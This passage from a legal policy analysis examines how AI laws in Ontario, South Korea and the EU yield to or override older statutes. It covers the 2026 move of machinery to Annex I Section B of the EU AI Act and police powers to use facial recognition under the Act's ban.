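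Section 12 also provides that the Act creates no private-law duty of care, which makes it hard to sue for negligence over a breach. The Act contains no fines. Someone could perhaps ask a court to order an agency to comply in future, since neither section rules that out, but they would first have to find out about the breach.

Section 15 matters less for AI. It makes directives from the Management Board of Cabinet, a committee of ministers, prevail over directives under the Act. The Act allows directives under it only on cyber security and on technology for people under 18, so its AI duties will come from regulations and technical standards.

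The police force in the face-matching example would have a much easier time if the AI rule had clauses like these. It would destroy any log that counts as a surveillance record after thirty days, even though the AI statute is newer. The duty to put up signs would give way to the police powers act if the two conflict. Human review would still be required, because no older law conflicts with it. But if an officer skipped the review, the decision to act on the match would still be valid under the AI rule.

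### Are the police covered?

The Act takes most of its definition of a public body from two freedom-of-information statutes. The Law Commission of Ontario's *Bill 194* (2024), a submission from the province's law reform agency, argued that neither statute includes police services, courts or tribunals, and warned that police could adopt facial recognition surveillance "without guardrails".

The submission was at least partly wrong about the police. Ontario's *Municipal Freedom of Information and Protection of Privacy Act* (1990) lists a "police service board", the civilian body that oversees a municipal force, as an institution. The Ontario Provincial Police is part of a ministry, and the 2024 Act covers ministries. *AI and Systemic Oversight Mechanisms in Criminal Justice* (McPhail, Pratt and Singh, 2025), a later paper in the Law Commission's series, accepts that boards are covered. It finds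 it less clear whether a regulation could also name the municipal forces, and notes that courts and tribunals are not on the list.

This uncertainty could matter because a board sets policy while the force runs daily operations. If a regulation named only boards, a force could argue that an officer's facial recognition search is not the board's use of AI. The government could remove the doubt without a new Act, since the municipal statute also covers any body that its regulations designate. For now, police boards write their own rules. In 2022 the Toronto board adopted an AI policy that has five risk levels and bars the force from adopting any technology in the highest one. This internal policy ranks below every statute and regulation.

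### The critics

Ontario's Information and Privacy Commissioner, Patricia Kosseim, objected before the bill passed. Her office's *Written Submission on Bill 194* (2024) noted that the bill provided no enforcement and no consequences for non-compliance. It also predicted that AI regulations would overlap with existing access and privacy laws, so that public bodies might receive "duplicative, or worse, divergent" instructions. Kosseim acknowledged that section 14 would resolve these conflicts, but she wanted to prevent them and asked that the minister be required to consult her office before making such rules. The legislature did not add this requirement.

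Two years later the office's main complaint was that the Act had so little content. Its research director, Christopher Parsons, called the Act "no more than an empty shell" until regulations exist (Urosevic, 2026, *Ontario’s AI Law is an ‘empty shell’, privacy watchdog warns*). In the meantime, the privacy and human rights commissions have published joint principles, according to Global News' *Ontario watchdogs release strategy for ‘responsible’ use of artificial intelligence*.

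*Ontario Bill 194* (Tessono, Gibson and colleagues, 2024), from the Dais, a policy institute in Toronto, argued that sections 13 and 14 would leave public bodies "significant room" not to comply, and recommended removing or changing both. Its example was the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, the federal force, which used Clearview AI's face-matching software. The federal privacy commissioner found serious gaps in how the force assessed new ways of collecting personal information. The case is evidence that police may neglect their duties when nobody checks, so it supports the objection to section 13. It is weaker evidence against section 14, because the force's problem was not a conflict between two laws.

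The Law Commission wanted a much fuller statute. Its ten recommendations included a mandatory public register of AI systems, an independent AI commissioner, a review within two years and no exemption for high-risk systems already in use. It had good evidence against relying on voluntary disclosure, since the province's public catalogue of algorithmic tools listed the same eight entries in June 2024 as in March 2021. But none of the recommendations would have changed section 14, so even if the legislature had accepted all ten, an older policing regulation could still have overridden the new register wherever the two conflicted.

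### The case for yielding

At a committee sitting on 21 November 2024, government members voted down every opposition amendment to the new Act, including a ban on scraping facial images from the internet for facial recognition (Legislative Assembly of Ontario, 2024). Brian Riddell, who spoke for them on most amendments, gave two main reasons. He said that AI changes quickly and regulations are easier to adapt than a statute, and that existing laws already cover matters such as privacy and whistleblowing, so repeating them would cause duplication and "potential conflicts".

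The worry about conflicts is hard to reconcile with section 14. If the legislature had added the whistleblower protections that Riddell opposed, any existing law that conflicted with them would have prevailed under that section. The committee passed sections 12 to 18 in a single vote with no debate, so nobody there had to defend section 14.

A better defence of section 14 is that it stops ministers from overriding privacy or human rights statutes without a vote. The Act itself contains little, and cabinet, not the legislature, will write Ontario's AI duties, so it would have been reckless to let regulations under the Act prevail over all other laws. If an AI regulation required hospitals to pool patient records to test diagnostic software, for example, the province's health privacy law would still protect the patients. Section 14 also spares public bodies from arguing about which law is later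 or more specific.

This defence justifies protecting some laws, but section 14 protects all of them, so a rule about the cheapest bid gets the same priority as the health privacy law. The drafters could have named the statutes that must prevail, such as the privacy and human rights laws, and left the rest to the default rules. That would have kept ministers from overriding people's rights while giving AI duties some chance of prevailing over an old purchasing or records rule.

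### Three older clauses that do the opposite

Ontario had already passed at least three statutes that do not yield in this way.

| Ontario statute | Operative words | Which law prevails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human Rights Code | "applies and prevails" | The Code, unless the other law specifically provides that it applies despite the Code |
| Occupational Health and Safety Act | "Despite anything in any general or special Act" | The safety Act and its regulations |
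| Accessibility for Ontarians with Disabilities Act, 2005 | "highest level of accessibility" | Whichever provision gives people with disabilities more access |
| Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act, 2024 | "the provision in the other Act or regulation prevails" | The other law |

The Human Rights Code has a paramountcy clause, the kind of clause that Canadian courts later treated as implicit in human rights laws generally. Its wording also avoids the dispute in *Lévis* because it covers any provision that purports to "require or authorize" conduct the Code forbids, so an older law that merely permits discrimination gives way too. An AI statute that banned secret face matching and used the same wording would override a police power to match faces secretly, even though the police are free not to use that power.

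The legislature can still override the Code, but only by saying so in the text of a bill, where opponents will see it. In 2022 Ontario did this in Bill 28, which imposed contracts on education workers and banned them from striking. The bill expressly applied despite the Code and despite parts of the constitution's rights charter. After protests, the legislature repealed it within two weeks. By contrast, a government can override Ontario's AI Act with just an ordinary conflicting regulation.

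The most important words in the priority clause of the Occupational Health and Safety Act are "general or special". They displace the presumption that specific laws prevail over general ones, which is the presumption most likely to defeat an AI statute. The clause gives the same priority to regulations made under the Act, so Ontario has been willing to let cabinet's safety rules override other statutes. However, the Act itself contains the main duties. Employers must take every reasonable precaution to protect workers, even if no regulation elaborates on this. This makes it easier to justify giving regulations so much power, because the legislature has already decided what they are for.

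The accessibility Act has a higher-protection clause, which lets older laws prevail when they are stricter. This seems like an attractive compromise for AI, and it works well when two rules can be compared on a single scale, such as doorway width. But AI duties often protect people in ways that are hard to compare. Keeping the face-matching logs for six months helps people prove that the system misidentified them, while destroying the logs after thirty days protects everyone else whose movements they record. A court would have to decide which rule is more protective before it could apply the clause. An AI law could reduce the problem by specifying whose protection counts, or by using a higher-protection clause only for duties like notice and human review, where one rule is plainly stricter.

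### South Korea's narrower clause

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, gives way to fewer laws than Ontario's does. Under the first paragraph of Article 5, the Act governs AI matters except where another statute contains special provisions. Under the second paragraph, later AI legislation should fit the Act's purpose, but the British housing cases suggest that such an instruction may not bind a later legislature.

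The first paragraph largely makes explicit the default rule that a specific law prevails over a general one. Unlike in Ontario, the other provision must deal specifically with the matter in question. A general statute on administration would therefore not displace the AI Act merely because the two conflict. A ministry's regulation would not displace it either, because the exception refers to statutes.

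It's less clear how special a provision must be to prevail over the AI Act. On a narrow reading, it has to address AI or automated decisions, as South Korea's credit information law does by letting people ask a lender to explain an automated assessment of their credit. On a broad reading, any detailed rule for a regulated activity would do, even one written before anyone in that field used AI. A records rule for police cameras would prevail on the broad reading but probably not on the narrow one. The narrow reading seems better, because the paragraph is about AI matters and the broad reading would let older sector-specific laws override most of the Act in the fields where it imposes the heaviest duties.

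Those duties apply to "high-impact" AI, which the Act defines by listing fields such as health care, energy, hiring, loan decisions and the use of biometric data in criminal investigations. Under Article 34, businesses that develop or provide such systems must plan how to manage risks, explain results where technically feasible, protect users, keep people in charge of the system and document these measures.

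Many of these businesses already answer to another regulator. Under Article 34's deemed-compliance clause, a business counts as having met the AI duties if it has taken equivalent measures under other laws, in the way a presidential decree specifies. The duties still apply, whereas a yielding clause removes an AI duty that conflicts with another law, even if that law offers no comparable protection.

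Deemed compliance, which treats measures taken under another law as satisfying the AI Act, is a good way to avoid duplicate paperwork. But it preserves the protections in the AI Act only if the decree requires a careful comparison of the measures and the regulator carries it out. For example, a medical device maker may have tested its diagnostic software for accuracy and kept thorough records, but nothing in device law required it to explain individual results. If officials compare the measures one by one, the maker must still prepare an explanation plan under the AI Act. If they treat approval under device law as covering everything, the maker no longer has to explain results, even though no law conflicted with that duty.

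### Why few conflicts have shown up in Canada

The choice of clause hardly matters if AI rules rarely conflict with other laws. *SCITUS* seems to support this view, as it found 23 overlapping requirements and two avoidable conflicts.

The overlaps are the more reliable part of the finding. Several governments ask for impact assessments, public information and human oversight, and an organisation can often do this work once and reuse it. This would help the hospital in the paper's example, which uses AI to read scans and may have to deal with federal medical device rules, Ontario's Act, privacy law and professional standards, each with its own kind of assessment. The overlaps are real, but the paper's author, Mohammad Etemad, works at Scitus Solutions, a firm that shares the framework's name and has an interest in showing that a single compliance programme can satisfy everyone.

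The count of two conflicts is much weaker evidence. Ontario had not yet made regulations for its AI duties when Etemad wrote, so those duties had no content that could conflict with other laws. Manitoba's public-sector AI statute received royal assent only in June 2026, a month before the paper appeared. The count will probably rise once these governments decide which logs public bodies must keep and what they must publish.

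Even a complete comparison of the laws' texts would miss conflicts that depend on the facts, such as whether a system's log stores faces. A city that discovers such a conflict may turn the logging off without any court or researcher hearing about it.

Clauses that make an AI law give way to other laws make conflicts even harder to count. An Ontario school board that drops an AI duty under section 14 because an older regulation conflicts with it acts lawfully, so it has no reason to report a problem. Ontario would need public bodies to record each time they rely on section 14 to find out how often this happens, but the Act doesn't require them to.

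## When does the EU AI Act give way to older product law?

The EU AI Act gives way to product law one sector at a time, according to a list in an annex. The EU changed that list in July 2026 after months of dispute over factory machines, medical devices and toys. The Act has no general clause like the one in Ontario's AI statute, which yields to any other Ontario law that conflicts with it.

### How the Act sorts AI systems

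The Act bans a few practices outright, such as social scoring. Most of its safety duties apply to the next tier, high-risk AI systems. Providers of some other systems, such as chatbots, only have to tell people that they are dealing with AI, and almost no duties apply to most remaining software. Separate rules cover general-purpose models, which can do many tasks.

An AI system can be high-risk because of its use or because of the product it belongs to. Annex III of the Act lists fields of use such as hiring, credit and law enforcement, and the police force's face-matching software would normally fall in this group. For a system to be high-risk because of its product, Article 6(1) says it must be a safety component of a product covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I, or be such a product itself. Those laws must also require an outside body to assess the product before sale.

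The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must then meet Articles 9 to 15, which require it to manage risks, check its training data, keep technical documentation, build in automatic logging, give users instructions, make human oversight possible, and ensure accuracy and cybersecurity. Other articles require it to run a quality management system and report serious incidents. Article 26 covers deployers, the organisations that use the system.

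### Sections A and B

Annex I has two sections. Section A now contains eleven laws, including those on medical devices, toys, lifts and radio equipment. AI in these products must satisfy both the AI Act and the product law, but the manufacturer follows only the product law's assessment procedure, which also covers the AI Act's requirements. Where the procedure requires an outside check, a notified body (a testing organisation authorised by a national government) does it. The manufacturer may also include its AI paperwork in the file that the product law already requires.

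Section B covers cars, aircraft, trains, ships' equipment and a few other products. Article 2(2) exempts high-risk AI in these products from nearly the whole Act. The provisions that still apply define which systems are high-risk, allow some real-world testing and amend the sectoral laws themselves. These amendments require the European Commission to take the AI Act's requirements into account when it next writes technical rules for the sector. The AI Act therefore does not require an aircraft manufacturer to check its training data, and the manufacturer will have that duty only when an aviation rule includes it.

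Section B combines an exemption with a fairly weak instruction to the Commission. The Commission must consider the AI Act's requirements when it writes aviation rules, but it has no deadline for writing them. Two years after the AI Act entered into force, the preamble to the 2026 amendments still stated that the sectoral laws were expected to incorporate the requirements "in due course".

### The move of machinery

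*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) moved machinery from Section A to Section B. It also gave the Commission a firmer instruction than the one for aviation. The Commission must add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, a 2023 law on machine safety, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Regulation 2026/1744 also postponed the start of the AI Act's high-risk duties for products to that day.

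The new requirements must reflect Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reports. They must also provide a level of protection consistent with the Act. The Commission will make them through delegated acts, which supplement or amend non-essential parts of a law. A delegated act takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, objects in time.

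A camera above a metal press might use machine learning to spot a hand in the danger zone and stop the press. The Machinery Regulation requires a notified body to assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. If the camera is such a component, it meets both conditions of Article 6(1) and is a high-risk AI system. The table compares the duties from August 2028 under the two sections.

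| Duty | If machinery had stayed in Section A | With machinery in Section B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Manage risks | AI Act, Article 9, and the Machinery Regulation | Machinery Regulation, with the AI requirements the Commission adds |
| Check the training data | AI Act, Article 10 | Only the requirements the Commission adds |
| Keep logs | AI Act, Articles 12 and 19, and the Machinery Regulation's one-year record of safety decisions | The one-year record, with what the Commission adds |
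| Report serious incidents | AI Act, Article 73, and the Machinery Regulation's duty to correct faults | The duty to correct faults, with what the Commission adds |
| Assign trained staff to oversee the system, and tell workers about it | AI Act, Article 26, which binds the factory | General workplace-safety law only |
| Pass a check before sale | Machinery notified body, against both laws | Machinery notified body, against the Machinery Regulation |
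| Face inspection after sale | National machinery authority, under both laws | National machinery authority, under the Machinery Regulation |

The same organisations check the camera under either law, but they apply different requirements, which could matter a lot for training data. Suppose the manufacturer trained the camera mostly on images of bare, light-skinned hands, and it reacts late to dark skin or gloves. Article 10 of the AI Act would require the manufacturer to look for that weakness in the data. The Machinery Regulation already requires the camera to work safely, and a notified body may find the fault in testing, but the manufacturer has no specific duty to examine the data until the Commission adds one.

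The loss of the factory's own duties is larger, because the instruction to the Commission does not mention Article 26. The delegated acts will amend Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, which binds manufacturers because it sets requirements for how machines are designed and built. The AI Act will not require an employer that installs the camera to tell workers about it, and the instruction does not direct the Commission to replace that duty.

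Protection of fundamental rights may also weaken. The AI Act covers health, safety and fundamental rights, but the Commission can add only "health and safety requirements" to the machinery rules. A safety rule can deal with the camera's late reaction to dark skin because the delay endangers workers, but it is a poor fit for a system that treats workers unfairly without injuring anyone.

### The dispute over sectoral precedence

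In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments to simplify the AI Act. In March 2026 the Parliament voted to go further and move every law in Section A to Section B. Germany had pushed for sectoral rules to take precedence over the AI Act, according to *Sectoral interplay set to be key sticking point in AI law* (Bertuzzi, 2026). A week later, *EU countries maintain diverging views on AI Act interplay with sectoral laws* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that Italy also backed the Parliament, while many other governments warned of legal uncertainty and the Commission opposed changing the framework.

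DIGITALEUROPE, an association of technology companies, makes the fullest published case for the move in its *Q&A* (2026). It argued that all the high-risk duties would remain and only the procedure would change. It objected that under Section A, the AI Act's requirements apply on top of product law even where the two cover the same ground. Medical device law, for example, already requires risk management, quality management and monitoring after sale. Some definitions also differ. In the Council of the European Union's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), Germany pointed out that the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation have different definitions of "substantial modification", a change big enough to require a new assessment. Retraining a model might therefore trigger a new assessment under one law but not the other.

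The association also pointed to practical bottlenecks. Only about 20 of the 44 notified bodies for medical devices planned to seek authorisation under the AI Act, and the technical standards that let manufacturers show compliance were late. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law*, only the quality management standard had completed its public consultation as of early 2026, and the others were still drafts.

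These costs are real but come from duplication, and few of these cases are conflicts as the *Lévis* ruling defines them. The claim that only the procedure would change is also wrong, because under Article 2(2) the high-risk duties stop applying directly to Section B products and return only if the Commission writes them into sectoral law. DIGITALEUROPE answered that delegated acts are faster than new legislation and that the postponement to 2028 left time to write them.

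The Parliament's text would have made the replacement even weaker. The association itself reported that, under this text, the Commission's sectoral rules "shall not go beyond" the AI Act's requirements. That wording sets a maximum for the new rules but no minimum.

The government of Cyprus, which chaired the Council's negotiations, found no support in the Council for moving all the laws. In the Council of the European Union's *Revised mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), it warned that sectors such as medical devices, toys and lifts would be "largely exempted from the high-risk rules" for the foreseeable future. Consumer groups, doctors, trade unions and the testing industry made similar objections. The testing industry's research group, TÜV AI.Lab, found that eleven of the twelve laws then in Section A had no requirements specific to AI (the exception was presumably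 the Machinery Regulation). DIGITALEUROPE, an association whose members pay for mandatory assessments, noted that testing companies earn money from them. Both sides therefore have a financial interest, but the count of eleven can be checked against the laws.

*Simplification Without Deregulation*, a joint paper by Denmark, Slovenia and Spain for the negotiations, described the requirements that would disappear after a move to Section B, including quality management, importers' duties, incident reports and registration in an EU database. Registration is a weak example, because the Act requires it mainly for the uses in Annex III, not for products. The paper argued more convincingly that experts were already writing standards any industry could use, and that moving each sector to its own regime would mean starting again in each one.

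The supporters' strongest comparison was with the sectors already in Section B. DIGITALEUROPE asked why AI in medical devices could not follow sectoral law, as AI in cars and aircraft does. One answer is that public authorities approve aircraft and car types before sale, whereas many Section A products rely on the manufacturer's own declaration or a notified body's certificate. Cars and aircraft are also hard to cite as a success because their laws had not yet incorporated the AI Act's requirements.

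In mid-April the Parliament rejected a compromise (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU lawmakers, countries butt heads on AI Act’s sectoral interplay*). Cyprus then asked the other governments how far they would go, giving them four options. The furthest included moving some laws, such as the Machinery Regulation, out of Section A. On 7 May the negotiators agreed to move only machinery, after the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, had promised to free industrial AI from a "regulatory straightjacket" (Bracy, *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules*). Medical devices and radio equipment stayed in Section A. The European consumer organisation BEUC complained that the deal removed critical AI systems from the rules, while DIGITALEUROPE called it a missed opportunity to help makers of medical devices (Bracy).

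The move was easiest to defend for machinery, because machinery law already dealt with machine learning. But German industry's influence seems to have mattered at least as much to the choice as any comparison of the laws. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, by KAN, a German body that represents occupational safety in standard-setting, reports that the machinery amendment was introduced at short notice and remained contentious for a long time.

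### What Hacker's research found about overlaps

The law professor Philipp Hacker studied the AI Act's overlaps with other EU law for the Bertelsmann Foundation, a German think tank. The foundation's summary, *Implementation of the AI Act*, reports problems in several sectors. In health care, contradictory requirements and a shortage of bodies to approve products could slow the adoption of AI for tasks such as diagnosing cancer. Carmakers face a double burden when they fit driver-assistance systems into existing safety and liability rules. Large online platforms that build in generative AI may have to analyse the same risks under both the AI Act and the EU's Digital Services Act. Companies also lack clear rules on when they may reuse personal data to train generative AI.

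Hacker found one arrangement that works well. Banks and other financial institutions already have to follow detailed rules on internal governance, and the AI Act treats compliance with those rules as meeting most of its quality management duty. Article 17(4) excludes risk management, monitoring after sale and incident reporting from this deemed compliance, so a bank must still do these under the AI Act. The clause was written after the two sets of rules had been compared, and it keeps the AI Act duties that banking law didn't cover.

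A follow-up study, *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025), recommended a broader move "toward a more sectoral approach" to high-risk products, along the lines of Section B. It drew on 15 interviews and a workshop with 15 participants. Companies complained of repeated documentation, conflicting definitions and overstretched notified bodies, while civil society groups warned against weakening the Act. The German AI Association, an industry group, supported the study and gave the researchers access to its networks. The interviews are good evidence of the burdens compliance places on companies, but they can't show whether people would be as safe under sectoral law alone.

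### Two narrower changes

The 2026 regulation also changed which systems count as safety components. A component still qualifies if it performs a safety function or if its failure would endanger people or property, but it now performs a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Systems used solely for non-safety aspects of matters such as convenience, efficiency or quality control do not qualify.

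A company can't keep its software from being classed as a safety component by calling it a productivity tool, because a further paragraph applies "notwithstanding" the exclusion and covers any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. For example, software that plans a robot arm's route for speed is still a safety component if it could swing the arm into a worker. But the provider makes this judgment first, and an authority might not examine it until after an accident.

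Under a related change, products that need an outside assessment only for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference, no longer meet the second condition of Article 6(1). This will mostly matter for radio equipment, which includes many connected consumer devices.

The regulation added a clause under which a high-risk system counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements if it satisfies the relevant conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 law on the security of products with digital elements. That law already contained the rule, so the clause mainly makes it easier to find. One of the conditions is that the manufacturer's declaration under the Cyber Resilience Act must cover what the AI Act requires. Without this condition, a product could qualify with secure passwords and prompt updates but no defence against attacks specific to AI, such as tampering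 with the training data.

During the negotiations, France raised the opposite concern, arguing in its written comments that the AI Act's own measures were not sufficient and that the general cybersecurity requirements should also apply.

Because machinery is now in Section B, the AI Act's cybersecurity article no longer applies directly to the camera above the press, and neither does the clause that deems that article satisfied. The Cyber Resilience Act applies to the camera in its own right, and the Commission will have to decide how the new machinery requirements fit with that Act.

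### Who decides what counts as equivalent?

For the laws that stayed in Section A, the European Parliament and Council added Article 2(13), which allows the Commission to limit specific duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 of the AI Act. The Commission can limit a duty only if the product law protects health, safety or fundamental rights at least as well as that duty does, and only if the limit does not reduce the AI Act's overall level of protection. The Commission must adopt delegated acts by 2 August 2027 that specify which systems and duties are affected and under what conditions.

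The Commission therefore judges equivalence first, and manufacturers can't decide for themselves that the product law they follow is good enough. The Commission has to consult experts from the member states, and the Parliament or the Council can then block the Commission's act within three months, or six if either asks for more time. After that, a government or an EU institution could ask the EU's Court of Justice to annul it.

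VDMA, the German machinery makers' association, had proposed a clause without this step, under which the AI Act would not apply to the extent that a more specific product law "covers such risks". The clause would have taken effect at once, and companies would have applied it themselves. It would also have required much less of the product law, because a law can cover a risk badly. Denmark, Slovenia and Spain objected for the same reason to proposals that would have deemed the AI Act satisfied wherever a sectoral law pursued the same objectives. Two laws can both aim at safe products and require very different things. Article 2(13) largely meets this objection, because it compares the protection the laws provide rather than their aims.

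But the regulation does not define "equivalent", and the answer will often depend on how the Commission frames the comparison. Take software that looks for tumours in breast scans:

- *Quality management.* Medical device law already requires a thorough system, so the Commission could probably limit much of Article 17 without loss.
- *Training data.* Device law requires clinical evidence that the software works, while Article 10 requires the manufacturer to examine the data for gaps and bias. Good clinical results might seem equivalent. They might also hide poor results for a group that had few patients in the trial.
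- *Logs.* Evidence that a product worked before sale doesn't replace a record of what it did afterwards, so it would be hard to justify limiting Article 12 on that basis.

It also matters whether the Commission compares device law with Article 10 as a whole or paragraph by paragraph. Strong clinical testing may outweigh the lack of a rule on bias when the Commission considers the whole article, but the missing rule stands out when it considers each paragraph separately. The text refers to "the requirement or obligation concerned", which favours the narrower comparison but does not settle the question.

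The words "health, safety or fundamental rights" have a similar weakness. Read literally, they would allow a product law to meet the first condition by matching the AI Act on safety alone. The second condition should then prevent a loss of rights protection, but only if the Commission does not offset that loss against better safety rules.

Article 2(13) may have little use. If TÜV AI.Lab's count is right and the one law with AI-specific requirements was the Machinery Regulation, none of the eleven laws left in Section A has any. The Commission could still find equivalence in general duties such as documentation and quality management, but it would struggle to find any for training data or attacks on the model, where the AI Act adds most. The regulation doesn't require the Commission to publish its comparison duty by duty. The test would work better if it did, because the Parliament, the Council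 and outside experts could then see which protections the Commission had judged equal.

### If the Commission is late

Delay has opposite effects for the two kinds of delegated act. If the Commission misses the August 2027 deadline under Article 2(13), the AI Act's duties for medical devices, toys and the other covered products start in full in August 2028, and companies do some compliance work twice. The same happens if the Parliament or the Council blocks an act. People keep their protection, and manufacturers have a reason to press the Commission to finish.

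Delaying the new machinery requirements would leave workers with less protection. The move to Section B took effect in July 2026 and does not depend on those requirements. If they are not ready by 2 August 2028, the AI Act's duties will not apply to the camera above the press, and only the Machinery Regulation's existing rules will. If the Parliament vetoed the Commission's draft as too weak, workers would also have even less protection until a new draft took effect. The regulation lets manufacturers use the AI Act's technical standards to show compliance with the new requirements until machinery standards exist, but those standards do not replace the requirements.

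Delay is a realistic prospect. In comments collected by the Council of the European Union, Denmark complained that the Commission had missed a February 2026 deadline for guidelines on which systems are high-risk. A legal deadline does not guarantee timely action. EU law required the Commission to adopt, by December 2013, delegated acts defining hormone-disrupting chemicals in pesticides and similar products. The Commission missed the deadline, and Sweden sued. In December 2015 the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had broken the law, but the Commission did not adopt the criteria until 2017.

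According to the preamble to the 2026 regulation, the August 2028 date is meant to avoid "a legal gap." The drafters could have closed the gap more reliably by keeping machinery in Section A until the day the new requirements applied.

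## Can police keep older powers once AI rules apply?

The EU AI Act bans police from using live facial recognition in public, and an older police law can lift the ban only if it meets detailed conditions set by the Act. European police keep most of their earlier powers to search recorded footage. British police still rely mainly on general powers that predate the technology. American cities have passed their own limits, which police have sometimes avoided by asking someone else to run the search.

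### The ban on live use

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(h) of the Act has banned "real-time remote biometric identification" in publicly accessible spaces for law enforcement. The term covers systems that identify people at a distance, usually by comparing their faces with a database, without a significant delay between capturing the face and naming the person. There are three exceptions, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a legal analysis by a privacy think tank, calls narrow. Police may use such a system where strictly necessary to:

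- search for specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people
- prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
- find or identify a suspect in one of the serious crimes listed in Annex II, such as murder, rape or armed robbery, if national law punishes it with a maximum of at least four years in prison.

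The police must first assess the system's effect on fundamental rights and register it in an EU database. Each use also needs prior approval from a judge or an independent administrative authority, according to *Article 5*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. In an emergency, the police may start at once and request approval within 24 hours. If the judge or authority refuses, they must stop immediately and delete the data, according to the European Commission's *Recital 35*. They may not use a match as the sole basis for a decision that harms someone.

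### Can an older police law lift the ban?

Police cannot rely on the three exceptions directly. The Act's preamble allows live use only where a member state has decided "to expressly provide" for it in detailed national rules. The rules must set out who can request approval, who grants it, who supervises the police, and which purposes and offences qualify. The member state must send them to the Commission within 30 days of adopting them.

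In the running example, the police powers act allows covert surveillance with a judge's approval. That meets one of the AI Act's conditions, but nothing in the example suggests that the older act mentions live facial recognition, lists the qualifying offences or provides for supervision and reporting. A city force in the EU therefore could not rely on the older act to scan a crowd, even if a judge agreed. The legislature could add the missing rules to the older act instead of passing a new one.

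None of the default rules would preserve the older power, because the AI Act outranks national statutes. The drafters also addressed a possible conflict with another EU law, the 2016 Law Enforcement Directive, which governs how police handle personal data and allows them to process biometric data when strictly necessary. The Act's preamble describes the ban as the more specific rule, so police can't use the directive to justify live scanning that the Act forbids.

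The Act preserves one older power. During an identity check, police may still use information systems to identify someone who refuses or is unable to give a name, without approval under the Act, according to the preamble in Springlex (2024), an unofficial copy. The officer has already stopped the person in these cases, so the system isn't picking faces out of a crowd.

The answer varies by country. Biometric Update's *All eyes on AI Act exemptions*, a trade-press report, quotes a warning of "some fragmentation", since each government chooses whether to allow the exceptions and may adopt stricter rules. The police provisions also differ from most of the Act in resting on the EU's power over data protection, according to *Prohibited practices*, an overview by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. Denmark and Ireland negotiated treaty opt-outs from parts of EU policing law, so these provisions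 do not bind Denmark and bind Ireland only in part.

### Searches of recorded footage

The Act treats a search of recorded footage as high-risk but does not ban it. *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024), an article on the legal blog Verfassungsblog, calls this distinction important.

| | Live use in public | Search of recorded footage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | Banned unless national law expressly allows it | Allowed if EU or national law permits it |
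| Offences | Listed serious crimes with a maximum sentence of four years or more | Any criminal offence |
| Approval | Before use, or a request within 24 hours in an emergency | Before use or within 48 hours, but not for the first identification of a suspect |
| Applies from | 2 February 2025 | 2 December 2027 |

The exemption for first identifications removes much of the approval rule's practical effect. Detectives mostly use face matching to identify an unknown person on camera, and the Act doesn't require approval for that if objective facts link the person to the offence. Approval matters mainly when the police already have a suspect and want to search footage for that person. The rule also forbids untargeted searches with no link to a crime, a threat of crime or a missing person.

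National law can also override the requirement in Article 14 of the Act that two people separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A member state can drop this requirement for the police if its law considers the check disproportionate, and an older police statute might be able to trigger this exception.

Until December 2027, the main protection comes from older law. Article 26(10), the rule on recorded footage, applies "without prejudice to" the Law Enforcement Directive, so the directive's strict-necessity test will still apply after that date. This savings clause protects people because the older law is in some respects stricter than the new one.

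### National security and secrecy

Article 2(3) exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whichever body uses them. A police unit that tracks foreign spies could therefore fall outside the Act. According to the preamble, though, the Act applies once someone uses the same system for ordinary law enforcement. But the officers who change how a system is used are also the people best placed to notice the change.

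The Act also makes exceptions to its openness rules for the police. Deployers of many high-risk systems must tell people when a system helps to make decisions about them. The police instead follow the notice rule in the Law Enforcement Directive, which lets governments delay, limit or omit this information to protect an investigation. Police must register their high-risk biometric systems, but in a section of the EU database that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read.

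The Act requires national authorities to report on live use every year and the Commission to publish aggregated figures. These figures could show how often police use the exceptions, but not whether a particular use was justified.

### Hungary's law on banned assemblies

Hungary's 2015 facial recognition statute covers numerical descriptions of faces, called templates, made from photographs in official records such as passports, identity cards and driving licences. On 18 March 2025, the Hungarian parliament extended the statute and restricted assemblies. *Hungary's Pride ban* (De Groot, 2025), a European Parliament briefing, describes how the new rules required police to ban events that breach a 2021 law against showing homosexuality or gender change to minors. The police used these rules to ban Budapest Pride.

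Hungary made attending a banned event an infraction, a minor offence that carries a fine. Police could previously use facial recognition only for infractions punishable by detention. The amendments allowed it for all infractions, including jaywalking, according to *New biometric surveillance laws in Hungary*, an analysis by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups.

EDRi describes two ways of running a search. In the standard procedure, experts at the Hungarian Institute for Forensic Sciences compare the images, and two of them must independently agree on a match. The check is weaker for infractions, the least serious offences. Police connect directly to the institute's system, receive the five closest matches and decide for themselves which one may be the suspect.

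#### Does it breach the AI Act?

The amendments are newer than the AI Act, but that gives them no priority over it. The dispute is about whether the ban covers what the Hungarian police do.

EDRi argues that the system counts as live. Police commonly film demonstrations and can open infraction proceedings on the spot, and the direct connection could give them a name within moments. Under the Commission's guidelines, a delay is significant at least when the person has probably left the place, so a search during a march would fall under the ban even though the software compares one still image at a time. EDRi acknowledges that parts of this account are assumptions based on the legislation and filed a freedom of information request to check them.

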